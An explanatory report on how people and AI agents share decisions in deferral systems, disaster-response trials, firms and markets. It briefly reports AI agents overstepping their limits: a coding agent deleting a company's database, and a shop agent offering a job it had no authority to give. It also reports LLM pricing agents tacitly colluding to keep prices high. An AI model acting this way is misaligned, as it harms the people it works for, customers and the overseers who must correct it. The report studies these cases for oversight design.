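Learning to defer differs from passing on whatever the model is least sure about. Suppose half the claims at the refund desk are for damaged goods and half are possible frauds. The model is right on 90% of the damage claims and 80% of the fraud claims, while the clerk is right on 97% and 70%. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send the fraud claims to the clerk, and the desk would decide 80% of all claims correctly, compared with 85% for the model alone. If the clerk's time is cheap enough, a system that learns to defer would send the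 clerk the damage claims instead, and the desk would decide 88.5% correctly.

The method depends on good estimates of how often the model is right. A model is well calibrated if, of all the cases in which it is 95% confident, it gets 95% right. Suppose it gets only 85% of them right. With the payoffs used earlier (10 for a correct action, −50 for a wrong one, 6 for passing the claim on), 95% confidence is above the 93.3% threshold, so the agent acts. The calculated average gain is 7, but the actual average is 1, so the shop would have done better to let the clerk decide. The agent's designers can find the error by comparing confidence with results, but only if someone establishes which decisions were correct.

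The person's skill can also change. If the clerk takes a course on fraud and improves from 70% to 90%, the system will keep handling the fraud claims itself, though it is right only 80% of the time. It can't detect the improvement because it no longer sends the clerk any fraud claims. Sending the clerk a small random sample of them would solve this, though it would mean more errors on those claims until the clerk improves.

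The opposite error occurs when the person's own judgement is the only record of the correct answer. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of a CCTV operator who trains a system to recognise intruders. The system treats the operator's judgements as correct, so it learns and reinforces the operator's biases. A system that used such data to learn when to defer would hand the operator far too many cases, because the operator would never appear to be wrong.

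Friday's first version had some of these weaknesses. It learned when to ask based on whether users said they wanted such decisions made automatically, rather than on how well their decisions or its own turned out. It also extended a few examples to cases they didn't fit.

### Language-model agents that ask for help

Agents built on language models can ask questions in ordinary words and understand the replies. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) mentions that such agents can clarify goals, request authorisation and double-check decisions. These requests have different triggers. An agent that asks whether a customer wants a refund or a replacement is unsure of the goal, as LookOut was. One that asks a clerk to check its reading of a photograph is unsure of its own judgement. An agent may also have to request authorisation for a £500 payment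 it is certain is correct, because a rule requires approval. An agent with a better model should ask fewer questions of the first two kinds, but it should request authorisation just as often until someone changes the rule.

The guidelines advise an agent to tell its human teammates about its capabilities and limitations at the start, and to show its data sources and how uncertain it is. They also recommend that teams allow for software updates and for changes in what people know, as when the clerk took the course. A designer can put some of this into the agent's standing instructions or its training.

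Yurrita and colleagues based the 24 guidelines on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers, and another 10 experts assessed them. This supports the advice reasonably well, but it doesn't show that an agent following it will ask at the right moments. The model must also be technically able to follow the guidelines. That is a large assumption for stated uncertainty, because a language model can write "95% sure" whether or not it is right 95% of the time. A firm would need to check such statements against results on its own cases before using them to decide who takes the next step.

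### When people refuse: the ORCHID trials

A person can also intervene without a request from the agent. ORCHID, the project behind the disaster-response prototype, studied this in AtomicOrchid, the game in which a planning agent gives instructions to players in the field. The players carry phones around an outdoor area 400 metres square and rescue targets before a simulated radioactive cloud covers the area. Each target needs two players with particular roles (an injured person needs a medic and a firefighter, for example), so the players keep forming new pairs. Only headquarters can see the whole cloud.

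In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, Ramchurn and colleagues ran three half-hour sessions with 24 participants, mostly students, eight to a session. Headquarters assigned the tasks without an agent in one session, while in the other two an agent sent assignments straight to the participants' phones.

| Session | Targets rescued (of 16) | Average health at the end (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
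| Without the agent | 8 | 40 |
| With the agent, first | 12 | 91 |
| With the agent, second | 11 | 72 |

The agent made 32 new plans in its two sessions. It made 24 of them because players had delivered a target to safety and were free for another task, and the other eight because a player had refused an assignment.

Human instructions often had little effect either. In the session without the agent, headquarters sent 43 task assignments. The players discussed only 15 of them and openly disregarded just one of those. Counting refusals can therefore give a misleading picture of who is leading, because people can also let an instruction pass without comment.

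The results favour the agent, and Ramchurn and colleagues suggest that its instructions may have been more timely because it sent them automatically after each rescue. But the comparison is weak because only one session ran without the agent, each session had different players, and a different member of the research team ran headquarters each time. A good or bad group could account for three or four targets. The researchers were not aiming for statistical significance, and the trials are more useful for showing how people deal with an agent's instructions than for estimating how much it helps.

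Players could refuse a task, but this did not give them the lead, because the agent still decided what happened next. After a medic refused a task, the agent excluded her from it and looked for another medic to work with the soldier she had been paired with. If it found none, it made a new plan for the soldier as well.

Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015), in *Agile planning for real-world disaster response*, warn that planning again after each refusal is inefficient because one player's "no" can disrupt everyone else's assignments while they wait. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2016), in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, describe the remedy of working out in advance what to do for each combination of refusals, so that the agent can switch quickly to an alternative when a player taps "reject".

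Fischer and colleagues also compared two roles for headquarters. In the "on-the-loop" version, the agent sent instructions directly to the players while headquarters watched and intervened if necessary, so the agent had the lead until somebody objected. In the "in-the-loop" version, headquarters could edit the plan and had to approve it before the players saw it, which gave headquarters the lead at that step.

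When instructions came directly from the agent, players discussed them with the people beside them before acting. When headquarters approved the plans, coordinators checked and corrected them, and the collaboration worked in most cases. The researchers conclude that having people in the loop may be preferable where unforeseen problems are likely. The agent could not detect a blocked road or an exhausted player, and an approval step gives someone a chance to correct the plan before two people set off. Approval also takes time, and in a game against a spreading cloud, as in the calculation for Friday, a better answer loses value with every minute of waiting.

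### What a handover must transmit

Even a well-timed handover fails if the new leader lacks the information to continue. The first thing to pass on is the goal, stated so that the recipient can choose another way to reach it. In *GeoFaham* (2026), a system in which software agents analyse maps and images after disasters, the coordinating agent may request the healthcare facilities within a disaster area without specifying how to find them. Similarly, a clerk learns more from "settle this claim fairly" than from "approve £240?", which allows only a yes or no.

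Whoever takes over also needs to know where the work stands. *GeoFaham* keeps a ledger of completed and pending steps, failures and unresolved dependencies. Before starting the next agent, it checks that each result the agent needs exists and is not just listed in the plan. A clerk would benefit from the same distinction, since "photograph requested" and "photograph received and checked" may look alike in a hurried summary.

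Open commitments are easy to leave out of a handover because they often concern people outside the conversation. The agent Friday kept separate entries for the team's original expectation, the team's current expectation and its own estimate. For example, a meeting might have been planned for 3.00 and now be announced for 3.15, while Friday's estimate was that the user would probably arrive at 3.30. If Friday had passed on only its own estimate, the user would not have known that colleagues were expecting to start at 3.15.

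The last item is the time left, which determines whether the recipient can check anything or has to accept the agent's suggestion. The recipient also has to know the handover has happened. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that passes on a decision by email may not know whether the user has read the message. Until the user reads it, the agent waits and nobody is making the decision.

Suppose the refund agent passes a £240 claim for a broken coffee machine to the clerk. It should tell the clerk that the aim is to settle the claim fairly, and that the order is genuine but the photograph shows a different model. It should also say that it has promised the customer an answer by five o'clock, that it has booked a courier to collect the machine, and that it is now twenty past four. If the message leaves out the courier, the clerk may reject the claim without cancelling the collection,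 and the van will still arrive at the customer's door in the morning.

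## How is the lead shared inside firms?

Firms share the lead between people and AI agents in three main ways. Agents work under human managers, software directs human workers, or an agent runs a whole unit, such as a shop.

### Agents under human managers

In *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), a worker with agents is a kind of manager who splits up the work, sets a budget and checks the results. The paper draws on a model by Demirer and colleagues in which a job is a sequence of steps, and a person, an agent or both together can do each one. If an agent does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last.

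At the refund desk, an agent might read the claim, find the order and draft a decision. A clerk who checks only the draft makes one check instead of three. This saves time, but it gives the agent the lead for longer, and a mistake in the first step may be hard to see in the draft. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. The model also predicts sudden changes. A slightly better agent may make little difference until it can reliably handle a longer run of steps, and then the firm redesigns the job around it.

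Two large experiments tested how people work with AI. In the first, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 2,234 people made advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked for 40 minutes in a shared online workspace with either another person or an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human, but nearly 95% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

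People with an agent produced 50% more ads each than people in human pairs. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Their ads were also more alike in wording. People with an agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer edits themselves. The agent wrote 58% of the text, while a partner in a human pair wrote half on average. People therefore wrote less and directed more, and they still decided what to submit. They also delegated more after praising the agent's work, with its share of the text rising by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes.

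By the same figures, a human pair made about a third more ads than one person with an agent, because the pair had two workers. The 50% therefore doesn't mean that an agent was worth more than a colleague. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to what one person could have done. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, with 4.9 million impressions, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or reading time. They estimate that the better text raised the click rate by about 1%, too little to show up in the overall comparison.

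The second experiment did include people working alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day on a real product problem from their own business unit, and experts who did not know who had used AI scored the proposals. The table shows how each group's average quality differed from that of people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations.

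| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 (baseline) | +0.37 |
| In a pair | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and adding a second person made almost no difference once AI was available. The difference between pairs with and without AI was not statistically significant, so the evidence that AI helps is much stronger for people working alone. Without AI, researchers proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical.

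The tool improved people's ideas more than their choice among them. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that human judgement still matters in selection. The tool only answered prompts, so the participants decided each next step and kept the lead all day. The experiment is good evidence of how useful AI advice is to a person who leads, but it provides little evidence about agents that act by themselves.

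The way a firm organises joint work can also make the work worse. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., in which a procedure for drafting documents synchronously with AI was associated with lower document quality.

### Who reviews the agents' code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A study this long can show what happens to human checking as output keeps growing, which experiments of a day or less can't. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to the shared codebase. Usually a colleague must review and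 approve it first, so the reviewer has the lead at that step.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as created by AI. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself caused a smaller increase of 46%. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

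The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company coped mainly by moving review to software.

| Share of all pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
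| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 by the end. On that scale, the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99, while the number with a human review that included a comment rose from about 39 to 65.

Reviewers had probably run short of time. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved twice as many as before. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found no problems, but better code is unlikely to explain the increase. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

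He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company also had unusually good conditions for AI, with no spending limit on the tools and many new projects, so output may grow less elsewhere.

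Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so software had the lead at the approval step for those changes.

### Software that directs people

On a ride-hailing platform, software does much of what a dispatcher and a supervisor would do in a taxi firm. It matches drivers with passengers in real time, based on location and timing, and raises prices when demand is high. Passengers rate the driver after the trip, and the platform can use the ratings to decide which drivers to keep. Research that Liu (2026) cites in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* found that digital systems increasingly allocate, evaluate, discipline and coordinate work.

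The software has the lead for most of a driver's shift, because it assigns the next trip unless the driver declines. A driver who declines loses the fare, whereas players in the ORCHID disaster game could refuse a task without penalty, and the agent then made a new plan. Declining affects only that trip, since the driver can't change how the software sets prices or matches drivers with passengers. The platform's managers and engineers decide those rules, usually without looking at any particular trip.

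Drivers still have some influence because they can adapt to the rules. A driver who expects prices to rise can wait before accepting a passenger. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that people on such platforms behave strategically, so designers have to give them reasons to cooperate and make the rules hard to manipulate.

Workers' formal rights to contest decisions depend on the law. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, lets workers ask for an explanation of automated decisions and for a person to review them. It also requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. That requirement achieves little if the person only confirms what the software found. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to remove drivers for alleged fraud was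 little more than symbolic.

### An agent runs a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, a version of Claude that the staff called Claudius, had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. In the first phase it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling things, especially tungsten cubes, at a loss.

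Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop did much better and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. The company had switched to newer models and given Claudius more tools, so it could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering.

Anthropic also put a second agent, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. It set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages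 for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite the CEO.

A clerk who approves claims without reading them might catch more mistakes with more time or information, but more time might not have helped the CEO agent, because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Another added agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, worked better. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

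The business recovered mainly because the people running the experiment intervened. One of their most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a customer's request. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts, and employees began to tire of haggling. Because these changes overlapped and there was no second shop for comparison, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

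Employees also stepped in when a decision went wrong. Both agents were ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, and another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire and that the wage was below California's minimum. Claudius also announced that an employee, Mihir, had been elected CEO, and the project's overseers restored Seymour Cash to the role. These interventions depended on knowledgeable colleagues seeing what the agents wrote on the company's internal chat. An ordinary shop's customers would have less chance to notice such mistakes and less reason to correct them.

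The agent, Claudius, led only on prices, products and dealings with customers. People kept the lead on purchasing, an important step, throughout. Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before it bought anything. People also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the trial grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. If such a business employs people to serve customers, the agent in charge may also direct those workers, as ride-hailing software directs drivers.

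### Why firms made of agents behave differently

Anthropic appointed the CEO agent partly to put Claudius under more pressure to perform. Pressure can work on an employee who wants a promotion or fears dismissal, but an agent has no career to protect. Liu argues that groups of agents divide and coordinate work as human organisations do, but that motivation, trust and shared experience do not hold them together. These groups depend instead on their instructions, records and tools.

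Information that human colleagues would remember, or ask about across a desk, therefore has to be in the message or record that one agent passes to the next. Liu calls the cost of making it usable there *contextual transaction cost*. For one event in the work, such as a handoff between agents, it is a weighted sum of six burdens:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,b_i$$

where $b_i$ is the size of a burden and $w_i$ its weight. The six are processing (the amount of text and the delay), the handoff itself, information lost in summarising, drift in meaning, checking, and governance. Adding an agent pays only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, different approaches and checking exceed this cost, the extra computing cost and any added governance risk.

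Suppose one agent at the refund desk reads each claim, a second decides whether to approve it and a third writes the reply. The first summarises a claim as "broken mug, photograph supplied" and leaves out that the photograph shows a different mug. The second then approves a refund that a single agent would have refused after seeing the photograph.

Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organisation and scored each form's efficiency, which combined quality with the chance of success and subtracted cost. A debating committee scored 12.7 points lower than a single agent, and a hierarchy with a manager scored 7.9 points lower. Agents with a shared memory scored 7.6 points higher than the single agent, and a system that changed its form to suit the task scored 11.4 points higher. Some of these differences follow from the simulation's assumptions, which set a larger penalty for passing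 on information when tasks were ambiguous or closely linked.

Runs with real language models gave a different ranking. With commercial models, the single agent scored 81 for efficiency, compared with 54 for the adaptive system and 45 for shared memory. Shared memory scored slightly higher than the single agent for quality, 94 to 92, but with only 12 runs of each kind, a two-point difference is weak evidence. Liu suggests that a single agent may be best for small, low-risk tasks that a strong model can already do, and that a group may be worthwhile when the work needs a lot of evidence or independent checking. The runs with real models support the first suggestion better than the second.

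An agent may also manage poorly even when it has useful information. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe early experiments in which an agent divided a project's budget among other agents. The project kept more of its quality when the agent only estimated how much each task would gain from more money and a conventional algorithm divided the budget. The algorithm's advantage grew as the budget shrank.

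Agents that share a model may make the same mistakes, so a second agent is often a weaker check than a second person. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a faulty claim with probability $p$, and their mistakes have correlation $\rho$. The probability that both miss it is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty claims and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%, and if they always make the same mistakes, the second review catches nothing new. Liu therefore recommends that agents use different models, tools and sources of evidence, and suggests that two such agents may give more diverse judgements than five copies of one. The same problem could affect automated code review if the reviewing software runs on a model similar to the one that wrote the code.

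Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, make a related argument about agents that shop for people. If the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, and each buyer is small, market prices will still reflect what people want. Mistakes that all go in the same direction can distort prices. A large firm has a similar problem if it replaces many clerks with copies of one agent. A hundred clerks will misread an unclear warranty in different ways, some too generously and some too strictly, but a hundred copies may all make the same wrong payment.

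### Decisions that no one delegated

An agent can also make a decision that no one has assigned to it. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted a database belonging to the software company PocketOS. An agent's technical access determines what it can do, whatever authority the firm has formally given it. Anthropic kept control of purchases by withholding the payment interface from its agent Claudius. Customers could still talk Claudius into a bad purchase, but it could not complete one by itself. An instruction to ask first would have worked only if Claudius followed it.

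Company law reserves some formal authority for people. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, the law puts a corporation's business under the direction of a board and requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. British law requires a company to have at least one human director. An AI agent can therefore be given the title of CEO, as Anthropic's Seymour Cash was in an office experiment, but it cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation.

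The Delaware rule governs who sits on the board, and directors can leave daily business to others. They can also have an agent analyse a takeover, draw up the options and recommend one. If they lack the information to question its recommendation, the agent has much of the real authority, as the software at the refund desk did when the clerk examined one claim in ten. A board of five people who approved every plan an agent gave them would still meet the requirement that directors be human.

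## How is the lead shared in markets?

Unlike a firm, a market has no manager. Each buyer or seller decides only its own next order, and all the orders together set the price, which affects what everyone does next. A trading program can therefore have the lead over one firm's orders, but nobody has it over the price. Programs also react to one another in thousandths of a second, so an error can spread before anyone notices it. If a trading program sells too fast, other firms' programs may respond to the falling price by selling too, whereas an overpayment by the agent at the refund desk affects only that claim.

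### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, as CNNMoney reported in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC (futures) and the SEC (shares), reconstructed the afternoon's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

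Prices were already falling on fears about European debt when a mutual fund decided to sell 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect the fund against losses on shares it held. Its staff could have entered the orders by hand or hired an intermediary, but they chose an algorithm and set it to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that quotes the New York Times, identifies the fund's manager as Waddell & Reed and adds that Barclays supplied the algorithm but left the settings to its customer. The algorithm sold the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same fund had combined manual orders with algorithms that took into account price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts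 took more than five hours to sell.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Who had the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund starts the sale. | The fund's staff hand it to the algorithm |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorb the first sales with other buyers. | The algorithm, over the fund's orders |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders begin to sell as well. The algorithm speeds up and the E-Mini falls about 3%. | Each firm's program, over its own orders |
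| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth. The price falls another 1.7%. | The same programs |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds. | The exchange's software |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-Mini soon recovers. | Mostly programs again |
| About 2:45–3:00 | Many firms' share-trading programs pause themselves, and some shares trade at absurd prices. | People at the paused firms; programs elsewhere |
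| After the close | Exchanges and an industry regulator cancel the most extreme trades. | People |

The algorithm followed only trading volume, which was misleading. In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, the algorithm would respond to that much volume by selling about 2,400 more contracts, though these traders had taken hardly any off the market. Faster trading among the programs thus made the algorithm sell faster, which gave the programs more contracts to trade.

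The fund's staff were best placed to take back the lead from the algorithm during the sale. They had 13 minutes between the start of the sale and the pause, and the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the rest by about 2:51, while prices were rising. No person could have understood what was happening and acted on it in the last 15 seconds of the fall.

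The exchange's software could act quickly enough to intervene, and it paused trading for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not complete any trades. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting buyers return. Five seconds is too short for people to deliberate much, so the pause did not give them the lead, and programs probably placed most of the new orders.

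People did get the lead in the share market, but the market got worse at first. When prices passed preset limits, many firms' programs stopped so that staff could assess whether the prices were a data error, how much their firm could lose, and whether the exchanges might later cancel its trades. Many firms then withdrew from the market. Some traded by hand but could handle only a few securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Each firm's handover to its staff was prudent, but together the handovers removed so many buyers at once that some shares sold for a penny. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

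Besides the fund's algorithm, a London trader, Navinder Sarao, was suspected of contributing to the fall. In 2015 US authorities charged him with placing large orders that day which he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. How much he contributed is disputed.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's staff had much longer to intervene. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), is part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

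The router contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was meant to stop the function once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's "on" switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers during the installation, and nobody checked the work.

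At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing staff error messages that named the old function. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, orders reached the eighth server and switched on the old function. Without its counter, the function kept buying and selling after it had filled the orders. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alert, did not show the limit and fell behind as volume rose.

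Technology staff then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still held the old function, so they began to make the same error.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty. The losses nearly bankrupted it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

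The router had the lead from 9:30 until Knight stopped it. For almost an hour and a half before that, staff could have kept the new code out of use. After 9:30, they could have disconnected the router at any time, but the SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to do so. They looked for the cause first because nobody had told them to disconnect the router before investigating, and the router was so fast that the delay cost an average of about $10 million a minute.

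### Halts, limits and cancelling all orders

In a statement on the staff's preliminary findings about the 2010 crash, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms". The SEC quickly introduced trading pauses for shares in the S&P 500 and later extended them. The rules that replaced these from 2013 stop trading in a US share for five minutes if its quotes stay at the edge of a permitted price band for 15 seconds. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole share market for 15 minutes. These halts offer people the lead by giving them time to check the news, withdraw an order or change a program's instructions. If nobody uses the time, the programs resume with the same instructions.

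Pre-trade limits can only block a trading program's orders. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders over preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong or duplicated. People choose the limits, and software applies them to each order. If the software blocks one order, the trading program can still send the next. The rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year.

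Knight was already subject to this rule in August 2012. Its staff had concluded that it complied, but they had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Earlier mistakes had not led to a wider review. After one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight mainly fixed the system involved.

Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. A person who gives that command and keeps the program off takes back the lead, because the firm sends no more orders until someone decides what to do. Software can also give the command, as in the automatic halts that *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, recommended after the Knight Capital case, but this only stops the program until a person takes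 over.

Neither kind of cancellation undoes completed trades. If Knight had stopped the router after one minute, it would still have held roughly $150 million of unwanted positions, assuming they built up evenly. Its loss on them would have been manageable. But if many firms cancel at the same moment, a market can run out of buyers, as happened with some shares in 2010.

### How prices can rise without an agreement

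A shop's pricing program also reacts to other programs, usually over days or hours. Suppose two sellers have similar products that cost 1 to make, and each sets a price $p$ in every period. In the model that most of these experiments use, the fraction of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

where the final 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy from neither. Each seller's profit is its margin times its share, $(p-1)q$. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives the competitive price in this two-seller market as about 1.47, and the price that a single owner of both firms would charge as about 1.93.

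At the competitive price of 1.47, each seller earns 0.22 per period, and at 1.93 each earns 0.34. If one seller cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.65, it earns 0.41 in that period, a gain of 0.07, while its rival earns only 0.19. But if the rival responds with the competitive price, both earn 0.22, so the seller that cut its price loses 0.12 in every period until prices recover. One period of retaliation therefore outweighs the gain. If each seller's pricing program observes the other's prices and expects a response, the programs can keep prices high without exchanging messages and without their owners knowing. Faster programs make this easier, because a price cut brings in extra customers only until the rival reacts.

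The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In a study published in 2024, Stephanie Assad and her co-authors examined the period after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it responded to rivals. In the study's 2020 working paper, margins rose by an average of 9% at adopting stations with competitors but did not rise at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did.

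Better demand prediction does not easily explain this pattern, because it would also help a station without rivals. Margins also began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. The evidence is weaker because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. Petrol is also nearly identical everywhere, and German stations must report price changes to a public database almost at once, so the result may not carry over to markets where rivals' prices are harder to see.

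### Language models as sellers

Earlier pricing algorithms needed long training, but a language model can start from a short written instruction. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the market described above for 300 periods. Each agent could see past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

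The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both instructions, but were much higher with the first, which produced profits close to those of a monopoly. A shop owner could easily write either instruction without expecting it to affect whether the shop competes.

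To find out why, the researchers returned to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set prices 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The notes therefore influenced the decisions, although the researchers had also erased some of the agent's other notes.

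The agents retaliated only mildly. With the first instruction, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other's price was about 1 cent lower in the next period. This response was far smaller than the full return to competition in the example above, and it would hardly deter a seller who knew about it. The agents' caution about price wars, which rarely happened, may have kept prices high as much as any punishment did.

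Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one time horizon. Real sellers face changing costs, new competitors and customers who learn to shop around, and a manager may overrule the program. But some objections have weakened. By August 2026 the researchers had repeated the result with GPT-5.2, and with noisy demand and sellers that used different algorithms. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

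Lee tested whether high prices depend on every seller using the same model. He put four sellers in each market for 200 periods and measured how much they earned of the extra profit available to a monopoly. Markets of four Claude agents earned 79% of it, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents earned none, because their prices drifted so high that customers left. Mixed markets overall were not significantly more competitive than single-model markets, but those with one seller of each model were. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to open with the highest price, but Claude and DeepSeek priced slightly below it and earned more, so the seller that pulls prices up need not profit most. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so the ranking may not apply to stronger models.

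### What competition law prohibits

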